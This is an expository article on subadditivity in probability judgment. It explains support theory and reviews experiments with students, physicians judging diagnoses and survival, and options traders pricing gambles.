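# Subadditivity in Probability Judgments by Domain Experts

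## Why the parts can be judged likelier than the whole

Subadditivity is the tendency to give the separate parts of an event probabilities that add up to more than the probability given to the whole. Psychologists have documented it mostly among students, but physicians and options traders show it too. It matters for any estimate built from a list, such as a patient's possible diagnoses, the ways a machine might fail, or the ways artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe.

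Suppose a traveller puts the chance that her flight will land late at 20%. A friend then asks her about the possible causes one at a time. She gives 10% to a late landing caused mainly by weather, 8% to one caused mainly by a technical fault, and 12% to one caused mainly by anything else, for a total of 30%. Each late landing has a single main cause, so the three cases don't overlap, and together they cover every late landing. Their probabilities must therefore add up to the probability of a late landing, a rule called additivity. To be consistent, she has to revise at least one of her four numbers, and her friend can point this out without knowing anything about airlines.

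Additivity also applies to a partition, which is a set of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. Their probabilities should add up to 100%. A person's probabilities are coherent when they follow rules like these. Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong, but an incoherent set always contains at least one mistake.

### Support theory

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in 1978 that people's estimates of how likely a system is to fail depend on how the possible causes are laid out in a fault tree, a diagram of those causes. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation for such results in *Support Theory* (1994), and Tversky extended it with Yuval Rottenstreich in 1997. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities.

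An event can be described as a whole (a packed description), as in "death due to an accident," or by listing its parts (an unpacked description), as in "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident." Both descriptions cover the same deaths. In a standard demonstration, people give a higher probability to death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause than to death from a natural cause.

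The theory calls each description a hypothesis. The focal hypothesis is the possibility that a question asks about, as opposed to its alternatives. If A is the focal hypothesis, B is the alternative, and exactly one of them is true, then the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Support can come from data, such as the local homicide rate, or from a mere impression. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the example of a student named Jim, whose support as a likely engineering major may consist of nothing more than his resemblance to the stereotype of an engineer. The unit of the scale makes no difference because only proportions enter the formula. A description with three times the support of its rival gets 3 /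 (3 + 1), or 75%.

So far nothing here conflicts with ordinary probability. The conflict comes from a second assumption, about what happens to support when a description changes. If A is a packed description of an event and A1 and A2 are its two parts, then

s(packed A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Koehler and colleagues illustrate this with homicide, which divides into homicide by an acquaintance and homicide by a stranger. The left-hand inequality compares the single word with the phrase that lists both kinds. The phrase covers the same killings but tends to call up more support. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, call this implicit subadditivity, because the packed description contains its parts only implicitly. According to the theory, a list can remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked, and it can draw their attention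 to possibilities they knew about but had not weighed. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, compare the effect to the measured length of a coastline, which grows as the map gets more detailed.

The right-hand inequality, explicit subadditivity, means that asking about two parts separately brings out at least as much total support as asking one question that lists both. Tversky and Koehler originally treated the two amounts as equal, but Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this assumption in 1997. People seem to form a single overall impression of a list instead of scoring each entry and adding the results. Rottenstreich and Tversky suggested that a person may start from one entry and then adjust too little for the others.

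### How much a packed alternative loses

A question about one outcome rarely spells out the alternatives. Someone who asks how likely a patient is to have appendicitis leaves everything else in a residual, the category of all that the question does not name. The residual is a packed description, so its support falls short of what its members would earn if a person considered them one by one. Koehler and colleagues express the shortfall as a weight w between 0 and 1. For four possibilities A, B, C and D,

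s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D))

If the four possibilities each have a support of 1 and w is 0.6, a person judging A compares a support of 1 with a residual of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and arrives at 1 / (1 + 1.8), or about 36%. The same arithmetic applies to B, C and D, so the four answers add up to about 143%, although each looks reasonable alone. With no discount (w = 1), each answer would be 25% and the total 100%.

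For n equally supported possibilities, the total is n / (1 + w(n − 1)). At the same weight of 0.6, ten possibilities would add up to 156%, and the total would stay below 1/w, or 167%, however long the list. So if the weight stays fixed, dividing the same event more finely gives a larger excess.

Two possibilities are a special case. The residual of A is then simply B, so there is no list inside it to discount, and

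P(A, B) + P(B, A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1

Binary complementarity means that the judged probabilities of an event and its simple negation add up to about 100%. It should hold even when both are broad categories. "Natural death" and "unnatural death" each cover many causes, and unpacking either into specific causes would shift the judgments. But as long as the wording stays the same, both judgments depend on the same two amounts of support.

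Binary complementarity distinguishes support theory from the simpler idea that people overrate whatever outcome a question mentions, which would make two-way sums exceed 100% as well. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this with 149 medical students in Toronto, using a written case of a man with a heart attack. A random half judged the probability that he would survive his hospital stay, and the others judged the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. When physicians each judged one of four outcomes for the same patient, their averages added up to 164%. The students' result also counts against the idea that people take a question as a hint that the outcome it names is fairly likely, because such a hint should have inflated their numbers too.

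The example's weight of 0.6 is realistic. Brenner and Koehler gave 186 students at the University of Waterloo the five films nominated for the 1998 Best Picture Oscar. A control group divided 100% among all five at once. Each of five other groups judged one film first, then divided the remainder among the other four. Every film received a higher probability when it was judged first. *Titanic* averaged 56% in the control group and 77% in the group that began with it, and the five first judgments added up to 135%. From these figures, Brenner and Koehler calculated how far each residual fell short. The weight was 0.83 when the film judged first was *The Full Monty*, a weak contender, and 0.38 when it was *Titanic*. In a second experiment, with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, the first judgments added up to 139% for the film award and 129% for the Best Actor award.

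Forgetting cannot explain much of this, since the instructions named all five films and *Titanic* was the clear favourite. Yet *Titanic* kept only 58% to 70% of its support when it was packed into the residual of another film. Attention is the likelier cause. Everyone in the analysis gave five numbers totalling 100% (Brenner and Koehler dropped 54 people whose numbers did not), but the first film still gained at the expense of the rest. Making people's answers add up corrects the total, while the discounting still affects how they divide the 100%.

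### Why more evidence can make the excess larger

*Titanic* had both the strongest support and the most heavily discounted residual, a combination Koehler and colleagues had predicted two years earlier. They reasoned that when the evidence for one possibility is strong, people put less effort into considering what else might be true. In the simplest version, the weight on the residual falls linearly as support for the focal hypothesis rises: w = 1 − b × s(A), where b is a positive constant estimated from the data. Evidence that fits every possibility equally well should therefore raise all of the judged probabilities together, which they named the enhancement effect.

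They tested it on 115 students and staff at Stanford University. Each participant read that a college student had taken a certain course and was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and then judged the probability of one of these majors. A separate group of 46 students rated from 0 to 10 how closely each course related to each major, and the researchers used the ratings as a measure of support.

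| Course the student had taken | Average relatedness to the four majors (0–10) | Total probability given to the four majors |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 7.3 | 218% |
| Western Civilization | 6.5 | 196% |
| French Literature | 2.8 | 161% |
| Modern Physics | 2.0 | 142% |

Statistics is a plausible course for all four majors, so knowing that someone took it should do little to tell them apart. Yet the judged probabilities of the four majors for the statistics student added up to more than 200%. The straight-line rule, with a single fitted constant, gave predictions that correlated 0.94 with the sixteen average judgments and were typically off by about six percentage points. For the statistics student, it predicted 61% for psychology, close to the participants' 59%, but 87% for economics, far above their 66%. In a later experiment, about suspects in two crime stories, the researchers could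 not show that the weight varied with support, so the direction of the effect is better established than its exact shape.

Another experiment in the same paper tested the effect of adding evidence to a case. Participants first learned only that Greg, a fictional student, had taken a philosophy course on logic, and their probabilities for the four majors added up to 148%. They then learned about his other courses, his jobs and his interests, a mixture designed not to single out any one major, and the total rose to 168% or 188%, depending on which details they read. On this account, an expert's knowledge can enlarge the excess over 100% rather than remove it, because an expert usually knows something in favour of every serious possibility.

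The same experiment shows both steps of the inequality. Most participants judged the probability that Greg, or a second student named Lisa, had a given major "rather than another social science". A smaller group of 31 people saw the alternatives named, as in "rather than Political Science, Psychology, or Sociology". Across the two students and three levels of information, the first wording gave totals from 138% to 188%. The second gave lower totals in all six comparisons, from 127% to 159%. Naming the alternatives recovers some of their lost support, as implicit subadditivity implies. The remaining excess over 100% fits explicit subadditivity, since even a fully listed residual receives less support than its members would if judged one at a time.

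### Sums within one person and across groups

Researchers can obtain these totals by asking the same person to judge every part and adding up the answers, or by asking a different group to judge each part and adding up the groups' averages.

The Stanford study of college majors used the first method. Each participant made all sixteen judgments, and only 7 of the 115 had totals of 100% or less. This result shows that individuals hold incoherent probabilities, which is a stronger claim than that a crowd does. The method is also closest to practice, because a person who adds up the probabilities she gave to the items on a list is using only her own numbers. Its weakness is that participants may notice what is being tested. Someone who sees the four majors in a row can make the numbers add up to 100%, and then the experiment measures arithmetic. Koehler and colleagues tried to prevent this by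 scattering the questions for each course through the questionnaire and giving the fictional student a different first name each time.

Comparisons between groups remove that opportunity. A person who sees only one of the parts has nothing to add up, so the answer reflects the wording of that one question. In a follow-up with 170 Stanford undergraduates, nobody judged all four majors for the same course, and the averages still added up to 187% for Statistics and 157% for French Literature. Random assignment makes such sums meaningful. If the groups differ only by chance, their averages should add up to what the average person's own answers would total if no question influenced the answer to another. Medians do not add up this way, so group medians can miss 100% even when every member of every group is coherent. A comparison between groups cannot show whether any particular person would stand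 by all of the parts after seeing them side by side.

The follow-up also asked some participants to estimate what proportion of the social science majors in a course had each major, instead of the probability that one named student did. Thinking in terms of frequencies reduces subadditivity but does not eliminate it. These participants' totals were lower, at 161% for Statistics and 111% for French Literature. Tversky and Koehler had reported the same difference in 1994.

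### When the parts add up to less

Support theory allows the judged probabilities in a partition to total 100% or more, but not less. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz showed in 1999 that judgments can nevertheless be superadditive, meaning that the parts add up to less than the whole. Their cases involved only two possibilities, where binary complementarity should hold and the total should be 100%. This might happen when a person knows almost nothing about either of two answers. Asked about one, they may find little evidence for it and give it 40%, then do the same for the other on a different occasion, without considering that the alternative is equally poorly supported.

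In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found two-way totals both above and below 100% in their experiments. They concluded that people process the focal hypothesis differently from its alternative, and they revised the basic equation to let the two count differently. This somewhat weakens the argument from binary complementarity, because two-way totals are often near 100%, like the medical students' 99%, but not always.

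Unpacking can also leave a judged probability unchanged or lower it. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical members of a category did not change its judged probability, while listing atypical ones reduced it. For instance, a description of death from disease that mentions only obscure illnesses might draw attention away from heart disease and cancer, which cause most such deaths. The researchers, one of whom had helped develop support theory, concluded that the theory in its existing form could not explain either result.

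Unpacking an event can remind people of possibilities and draw attention to them, but it also makes the description longer and harder to take in. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. In their six studies, unpacking often made an event seem less probable.

Breaking a description into its components still usually raises people's estimates, as support theory predicts. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) reports this effect for estimates of carbon dioxide emissions in a travel experiment. But Redden and Frederick found that added detail can lower estimates, especially when people could already call the details to mind easily. Many experts can do this with a list from their own field. Reminders help them less than they help students, so the size of the effect among students is a poor guide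 to its size among professionals.

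## Physicians judging diagnoses and survival

Physicians are a good test of whether professional knowledge prevents subadditivity, because listing possibilities is part of their job. When a patient arrives with chest pain, the doctor lists the conditions that could explain the symptoms, called a differential diagnosis, and decides which are likely enough to act on. An experienced doctor should rarely need a reminder that a condition exists.

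Probability estimates also affect treatment. Under the threshold approach, a doctor neither tests for nor treats a disease whose probability is below a lower threshold, treats it without testing if the probability is above an upper threshold, and orders tests if it lies in between. If the upper threshold is 60%, a doctor who puts the disease at 65% when the evidence warrants 45% will treat a patient who should first have been tested. Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, point out that the approach is valid only if the doctor's estimate is a true probability and reasonably accurate.

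### Four experiments from 1995

Only two of the four experiments by Redelmeier and colleagues used qualified doctors. The other two used fourth-year medical students at the University of Toronto.

At Stanford, 59 house officers (doctors in hospital training) read about a 22-year-old actress with 12 hours of pain in her lower right abdomen. Half, chosen at random, estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a list that also included appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. Everyone read that the patient had only one condition, so each doctor's probabilities should add up to 100%.

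"None of the above" on the short list covers the same conditions as the three extra diagnoses plus "none of the above" on the long list. Both groups of doctors read the same facts about the patient, but those who saw the short list gave these conditions a probability of 50%, while those who saw the long list gave them probabilities that added up to 69%. The long-list group therefore gave less probability to the other two diagnoses. Gastroenteritis dropped from 31% to 16%, and ectopic pregnancy, by subtraction, dropped from about 19% to about 15%.

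These figures allow a rough comparison with the students who judged the Oscar nominees. On the short list, the residual received as much probability as the two named diagnoses together (50 to 50). On the long list, the possibilities it covered received 2.2 times as much as those two diagnoses (69 to 31). If support for the two named diagnoses stayed the same, the packed residual had about 45% as much support as its parts had when listed. The range for the film nominees was 38% to 83%, so these doctors discounted the residual about as heavily as the students did.

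Redelmeier and colleagues left open whether the longer list reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked or drew attention to diseases they already had in mind. Doctors are unlikely to have overlooked appendicitis, the best-known cause of pain in that part of the abdomen. The researchers' second experiment ruled out memory as a factor. They gave 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University the case of a 67-year-old retired farmer in hospital with an uncomplicated heart attack, and asked each about one of four outcomes.

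| Outcome the physician judged | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
| Survives the admission but dies within one year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 134% to 194%. It is wide because only about 13 physicians judged each outcome, but even its lower end is far above 100%. Attention explains the excess better than forgetting does, because the four outcomes just divide up the patient's remaining life, and every physician knows that a man might live for five more years. The physicians who judged survival beyond ten years left 31% for the three shorter outcomes, while the physicians who judged those outcomes separately gave them a total of 95%. All four groups also overestimated the frequencies in the medical literature, so in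 this case the separate judgments were too high.

In the third experiment, the Toronto students answered the two-way question about the same farmer, and their answers totalled 99%, with a confidence interval from 94% to 104%. Redelmeier and colleagues concluded that people overestimate what a question specifies at the expense of what it leaves unspecified. One weakness of the comparison is that the respondents changed along with the number of outcomes. The researchers did not put the two-way question to the experts in Tel Aviv, so the claim that experts' judgments are complementary rests on the students' answers.

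The students' total also counts against the idea that doctors take the question as a hint. Redelmeier and colleagues accepted that a hint may contribute to the effect, but gave two further reasons why it could not fully explain it. The Tel Aviv physicians knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to take their own question as a hint. And in earlier, non-medical experiments, the effect persisted even when participants knew that the researchers had chosen the focal hypothesis at random.

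The fourth experiment concerned a decision instead of a probability. In it, 148 Toronto students read about a 43-year-old journalist with lupus, an autoimmune disease, who had had a fever and headache for two days. She was tender over the frontal sinuses and didn't look sick. One version of the case ended with the remark that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other version listed sinusitis along with four more serious conditions, such as an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. With the short version, 20% of students recommended a CT scan of the head, compared with 32% with the long one.

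This result shows that unpacking can change what people do, but it is weaker evidence about probability judgment than the other results. The students gave no probabilities, so the experiment cannot show that more of them favored the scan because the serious diagnoses seemed more likely. It is also harder here to rule out that the wording acted as a hint, since a student who reads about bleeding around the brain may conclude that the case writer thinks it worth checking.

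### Totals when nobody insists on 100%

The Stanford doctors had to make their probabilities add up to 100%, and each Tel Aviv physician gave only one probability, so neither experiment shows how a doctor judges a whole list of diagnoses without that constraint. Cahan, Gilon and colleagues (2003), in *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision-making*, asked 84 residents and trained physicians in family medicine, internal medicine and cardiology to estimate the probability of each diagnosis in the differential for a patient with chest pain. The totals exceeded 100% for 65% of participants. The average total was 137%, and individual totals ranged from 44% to 290%.

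About a third of the doctors gave totals of 100% or less. A total below 100% need not be a mistake, since a doctor may suspect a condition that is not on the list, but a total above 100% is always a mistake if the diagnoses are mutually exclusive. Newman and Kohn (2018) note in *Cognitive Errors in the Diagnostic Process* that these diagnoses were intended to be.

A belief that patients can have several illnesses at once is an unlikely source of the excess. A doctor who didn't treat the diagnoses as mutually exclusive could reach 137% without contradiction, but health workers seem to make the opposite mistake. In *The Fallacy of a Single Diagnosis*, Redelmeier and Shafir (2023) gave 200 health workers the case of a 27-year-old intensive care nurse with a fever, fatigue and a sore throat. When they read that a test had confirmed mononucleosis, 17% judged her chance of also having COVID to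 be below the local average, compared with 5% when they read that the test had ruled mononucleosis out. Neither infection protects against the other, so these respondents were wrongly treating one illness as evidence against the other. People who reason this way should produce totals closer to 100%.

Newman and Kohn's fuller account of the chest pain case suggests another source of the excess. The patient was a 58-year-old woman whose pain had come and gone for two days. The doctors' estimates for active coronary artery disease ran from 1% to 99%, with a median of 65%. Their average estimate for aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, was 16%, higher than for acid reflux or anxiety. Yet among patients with chest pain, inadequate blood flow to the heart is thought to be 50 to 500 times as common as dissection. At those ratios, a doctor who puts coronary disease at 65% should put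 dissection at about 1% or less. Newman and Kohn suspect that clinicians asked for a probability usually report how concerned they are, since a missed dissection can be fatal, unlike missed reflux. If so, estimates for a list with several dangerous diagnoses would add up to too much even if the doctor had thought carefully about every alternative.

Witteman and colleagues came closer to repeating the Stanford experiment. They sent questionnaires to 300 randomly chosen general practitioners in the Netherlands, and 86 replied. The first case was the one with abdominal pain that Redelmeier and colleagues had used, and two more cases followed the same plan. A short list had two diagnoses and "other", and a long list replaced "other" with three more diagnoses and a new "other". The instructions began "Given that the patient has only one of the following illnesses", which implies a total of 100%,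 but did not ask the doctors to check the sum. The doctors marked each probability on a separate scale, and the researchers measured the marks with a ruler. Adding up the average answers gives these totals:

| Case | Total, short list | Total, long list | "Other" on the short list | The same conditions on the long list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (the Stanford case) | 122% | 182% | 66% | 123% |
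| Second case | 121% | 168% | 33% | 84% |
| Third case | 121% | 198% | 37% | 112% |

Nearly all of the increase came from "other". The averages for the two diagnoses on both lists moved by six percentage points at most, while the conditions inside "other" gained between 51 and 75 points once the list named some of them. In the Stanford experiment the total was fixed, so that gain had to lower the probabilities of gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy. The Dutch doctors' total was not fixed, so it rose with the gain.

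When Witteman and colleagues rescaled the doctors' answers for the Stanford case to add up to 100%, the results matched the earlier ones. "Other" received about 54% of the total on the short list and 68% on the long one, compared with 50% and 69% at Stanford. This suggests that the two groups were making the same judgments, and that the instruction to reach 100% only hid the excess. Whether the scale had numbers, words or both made little difference, though in the third case the effect of unpacking was largest when the doctors had only words.

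### Seniority and specialty

*Clinical experience did not reduce the variance in physicians' estimates* (Cahan, Gilon and colleagues, 2005) compared residents with specialists at four teaching hospitals in Jerusalem. Of the 125 physicians approached, 86 estimated the probability of disease in three patients with chest pain. The two groups' average estimates were very similar, but the specialists' estimates varied slightly more in all three cases, with standard deviations of 20.7, 21.0 and 19.1 percentage points, compared with 16.4, 20.5 and 14.9 for the residents.

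The comparison covers estimates of disease, not totals, so it bears on subadditivity only indirectly. But a total is too high only when some of the estimates in it are too high, and specialists whose estimates resemble those of residents are unlikely to have much smaller totals. The Dutch survey is consistent with this, since in twelve further cases that each asked for a single probability, the doctors' answers were unrelated to their age or years of practice.

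Specialty affects which diagnoses a doctor favours more than seniority does. In *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, 32 board-certified physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine worked through four cases each. They thought of more diagnoses within their own field than outside it, and gave the ones within it higher probabilities. Support theory would predict roughly this, since a cardiologist can recall more evidence for a heart condition than for a lung condition. If a hospital asks a different specialist about each disease on a list and adds up the probabilities, the excess may therefore be larger than if one doctor judged them all.

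Physicians can make very large errors when asked about a single disease. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports a survey of 414 family physicians with an average of 17 years of professional experience. Their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer in a described patient, before any test, was 10%, while the evidence put it at 0.2%. For cervical and colorectal cancer, their median estimate was 5%, against 0.01% and 0.06% respectively. The survey did not test subadditivity, and the errors could come from not knowing how rare these cancers are rather than from neglecting the alternatives.

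### Outcomes that need two steps

A doctor can also divide an outcome into successive steps that must all happen. The probability of the outcome is then the product of the steps' probabilities, rather than their sum as with separate causes, and each step is judged assuming the earlier ones succeeded. If a treatment has a 70% chance of passing each of two steps, its overall chance is 49%.

Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, studied such sequences after a case in which misguided counselling about probabilities contributed to the loss of a child during a long labour. They surveyed 215 specialists in three separate groups. Obstetricians considered a baby whose brow was coming first. For a vaginal delivery to succeed, the baby has to turn to a better position and then come out safely. Lung specialists considered a small growth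 found by chance on a scan. A biopsy reveals cancer only if the growth is cancerous and the biopsy detects it.

| Group | Doctors | Overall estimate at least as high as one of its steps | Average excess over the product of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetricians, overall estimate first | 67 | 75% | 12.8 points |
| Lung specialists, overall estimate first | 84 | 87% | 19.8 points |
| Obstetricians, steps first | 64 | 70% | 18.0 points |

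A sequence cannot be more likely than any of its steps, so a doctor who rated the whole sequence as more likely than one step committed the conjunction fallacy. About 12% of the doctors rated it as more likely than both steps. These figures understate the errors, because a doctor who gave 70% to each step and 69% to the whole would not have counted as committing the fallacy, although the correct answer was 49%. Only one of the 215 doctors gave an overall estimate exactly equal to the product of their estimates for the steps.

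The obstetricians who estimated the steps first did not do significantly better, although Arkes and colleagues had expected them to because splitting a problem into pieces often improves people's answers. Many of these doctors had just written down two round numbers, and the researchers concluded that they did not know the multiplication rule or did not recognise that it applied. Years since qualifying were not significantly related to the size of the error in any group.

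These doctors' direct judgments were higher than their own steps implied, whereas in the Dutch survey the parts added up to more than the whole. The results differ because adding the probabilities of alternative causes tends to give a higher number than a direct estimate, while multiplying the probabilities of successive steps tends to give a lower one. In each of these medical studies, splitting the outcome changed the answer, but neither comparison alone shows which number is closer to the truth.

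### Whether listing the alternatives helps

Redelmeier and colleagues saw no simple way to eliminate the effect, but recommended that doctors break up broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For example, a doctor who suspects gastroenteritis would weigh it against appendicitis, a kidney infection and other named conditions, instead of against "something else". The researchers thought unpacking the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis might also reduce overconfidence. Their Stanford data support this, since the longer list halved the probability doctors assigned to gastroenteritis.

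Other attempts to reproduce that benefit have had mixed results. LeBlanc (1996), in *The Effects of Manipulating the Degree of Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis*, showed 58 medical students at McMaster University photographs and short histories of 16 patients. Some students read one suggested diagnosis for each patient, some read the same diagnosis among five, and some had to propose their own. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the likelihood of the main diagnosis at an average of 5.26 when they saw it alone and 5.56 when they saw it among five. The three groups did not differ significantly overall, but the rise was significant in a comparison across cases, so if anything the list made the students more confident in that diagnosis.

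LeBlanc argued that rival diagnoses must be plausible to weaken the favourite. If one diagnosis clearly dominates, listing weak competitors can make it look even stronger, and a second experiment with general-knowledge questions supported this. The scale may also have contributed. Ratings from 1 to 7 do not need to add up to a fixed total, so a student could give a rival a high rating without lowering the favourite's.

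Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, tested whether seeing a list of possible diagnoses affects practising doctors' judgments. In their first experiment, 194 family physicians in England read two brief cases, gave a diagnosis for each and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. In one of the two cases, they then saw a list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses. In both cases, they went on to read further findings that were partly ambiguous. Certainty in the initial diagnosis fell by 0.99 points with the list and by 0.72 without it, and doctors changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Two further experiments also found no clear and consistent effect.

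The lists often included the doctor's own diagnosis, and Kourtidis and colleagues suspect that seeing it made some doctors more confident. Redelmeier and colleagues had instead proposed unpacking only the alternatives. The English doctors also read the list without assigning each diagnosis a probability, so they never had to decide how much of their certainty to give the alternatives.

Based on their Dutch results, Witteman and colleagues gave stricter advice. They recommended that experts estimate all the possibilities together, that whoever collects the estimates make them add up to exactly 100%, and that the options be well-defined events instead of a vague "other". Making the estimates add up to 100% would not be enough on its own, because the Stanford doctors' estimates did so and still depended on the length of the list. Removing "other" addresses the discounting directly, but is possible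 only when someone can name everything that might be wrong with the patient.

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* reports a randomised experiment that shows the danger of an incomplete checklist. Participants wrote down the possible diagnoses for a set of cases. The correct diagnosis appeared in 69% of their lists when they were simply prompted to think of alternatives, 89% when they had a checklist that included it, and 66% when they had a checklist that omitted it. Their lists were about the same length in all three conditions, so a checklist that lacked the right answer did not prompt them to look further for it.

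## Options traders and trial lawyers

A doctor whose probabilities add up to 137% usually suffers no direct loss from the mistake, but options traders and trial lawyers sometimes do. An option is a right to buy or sell a stock at a fixed price until a set date, so a trader who overrates the chance of a rise will pay too much for options that profit from one. A trial lawyer who overrates the chance of winning may talk a client out of a good settlement. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) argue that a lawyer's reputation ultimately depends on forecasting how cases will end, since clients will not stay with someone who recommends lawsuits that fail. If the risk of losing money or reputation taught people to make their probabilities add up, traders and lawyers should have learned to do so.

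### Known odds and unknown odds

Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, asked professional options traders to price gambles. Some gambles had stated odds, while the payoff of others depended on the future value of a stock, so the traders had to judge those odds themselves.

Mattos, Garcia and Pennings (2007) describe the procedure in *Insights into Trader Behavior*. When the odds were known, the traders compared two gambles, one of which was missing an amount, and filled in the amount that would make them equally attractive. For the stock gambles, they named the lowest price at which they would sell the gamble. They also judged the probabilities of the stock events directly. The amounts ranged from $0 to $150, and the traders could not lose money.

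When the traders knew the odds, their prices matched expected value, which is the payoff multiplied by its probability. A one-in-three chance of $150, for example, has an expected value of $50. Their prices for the stock gambles did not follow expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. A given increase in likelihood raised the price more when it made an impossible payoff possible or a possible payoff certain than when it only made a possible payoff more likely.

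For example, a trader might see equally good reasons to expect a stock to close next month below $85, between $85 and $95, or above $95.

| The contract pays $150 if the stock closes | Price at equal odds | Price that follows the traders' pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Below $85 | $50 | $60 |
| At $95 or below | $100 | $90 |
| At any price | $150 | $150 |

In the right-hand column, the first price range adds $60 to the contract's value, the second adds $30 and the third adds $60. A trader who prices the three ranges separately asks $60 for each, or $180 for contracts that together pay exactly $150. Support theory gives the same numbers if the residual keeps 75% of its support, since 1 / (1 + 0.75 × 2) is 40%, and 40% of $150 is $60. The example also satisfies binary complementarity, since a contract on a close above $95 costs $60 and a contract on any other close costs $90, for a total of $150.

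### Belief or taste for risk

Prices like these do not by themselves prove that a trader's probabilities are incoherent. A trader could hold perfectly coherent beliefs and still give some probabilities too much weight when turning them into a price. Prospect theory, the main psychological alternative to expected utility theory, includes a distortion of this kind. Mattos and colleagues use a common formula for it:

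w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

Here p is the probability, w(p) is the weight it receives in a decision, and γ sets the strength of the distortion. At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. At γ = 0.65, a 10% chance gets a weight of about 18% and a 90% chance about 79%. Ten outcomes, each with a known 10% chance, would then have a total weight of about 179%, even though the decision maker knows the probabilities add up to 100%.

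The gambles with known odds show whether the traders did this. If a trader values money in proportion to its amount, the price of a contract that pays x when event E occurs is

price = x × w(P(E))

where P(E) is the trader's probability for the event. With known odds, P(E) is simply the number the researchers supplied, and the traders' prices came to x × P(E), so they were applying no distortion. The same traders' prices for stock contracts, divided by the payoff, should therefore reveal their probabilities for the stock events. These implied probabilities were subadditive. So were the probabilities that the traders stated outright, for which neither selling nor attitude to risk comes into play. Fox and colleagues concluded that the distortion lay in the judged probabilities.

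The inference assumes that traders treat probabilities the same way whether they are given them or estimate them themselves. Many people dislike betting on unknown odds, which would violate this assumption, but that dislike should lower the prices of the stock contracts, so it cannot explain a total that is too high.

Other financial professionals also distort known odds. Mattos and colleagues tested traders at the Chicago Board of Trade, mostly grain traders, and found that most overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Kammoun, in *Do financial professionals behave according to prospect theory?*, found that private bankers and fund managers also violated expected utility theory, avoiding risk when they stood to gain and seeking it when they stood to lose. Experience does not reliably reduce such biases. Haigh and List found in 2005 that professional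 traders were more prone than students to weigh losses heavily and judge each bet in isolation. The traders of 1996 faced small amounts and no losses, which may have made it easier to stick to expected value. Professionals with more at risk could both judge probabilities incoherently and weight them in a distorted way, and it would be impossible to separate the two effects from prices alone.

### What options traders are experts in

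An option can be priced without judging how likely any outcome is. Suppose a stock costs $100 and will be worth either $120 or $90 next month, and an option gives its owner the right to buy the stock for $100 at that time. The option will be worth $20 or nothing. A trader can get the same payoff by borrowing $60 without interest and buying two thirds of a share for $66.67. If the stock rises, the holding is worth $80, which leaves $20 after repaying the loan. If it falls, the holding is worth $60, which leaves nothing. The trader spends $6.67 beyond the loan, so the option should also cost $6.67, whether the chance of a rise is 30% or 80%. If it cost more, a trader could sell the option, set up the loan and stock purchase, and keep the difference. Such riskless profit from mismatched prices is called arbitrage.

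Abbink and Rockenbach (2005), in *Option Pricing by Students and Professional Traders*, compared students with traders from a German bank in an experiment built on this principle. The students mistakenly let the probabilities influence their prices, but with experience they learned to exploit more of the arbitrage. The professionals correctly paid less attention to the probabilities, apparently because of their training, but they performed worse than the students overall.

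The options traders could use a probability once they had one, as their prices for known odds show. But their daily work may give them far less practice at estimating the probability of a price range, because much of it consists of pricing one security against another. The 1996 result is therefore good evidence that financial sophistication does not prevent subadditivity, but weaker evidence about people who spend their days making explicit forecasts and checking the results.

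### What arbitrage can remove

Even if individual traders hold incoherent probabilities, market prices might not reflect them. Suppose three contracts each pay $1 if the stock closes in a particular range, the ranges cover every possible closing price without overlapping, and each contract trades at 40 cents. Someone who sells one of each collects $1.20 and owes exactly $1 wherever the stock closes. Anyone who notices can make this trade without an opinion about the stock, and their selling pushes the prices down until they add up to about $1.

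The trade corrects only the sum of the prices. Prices of 33, 33 and 33 cents leave no such profit, and neither do prices of 20, 60 and 20 cents, though at most one of these sets can be right. Similarly, when Brenner and Koehler's students divided 100% among the Oscar nominees, their totals were correct, but a film still received a higher probability if they judged it first. A market's prices can therefore be coherent and still depend on how its organisers divided up the possible outcomes.

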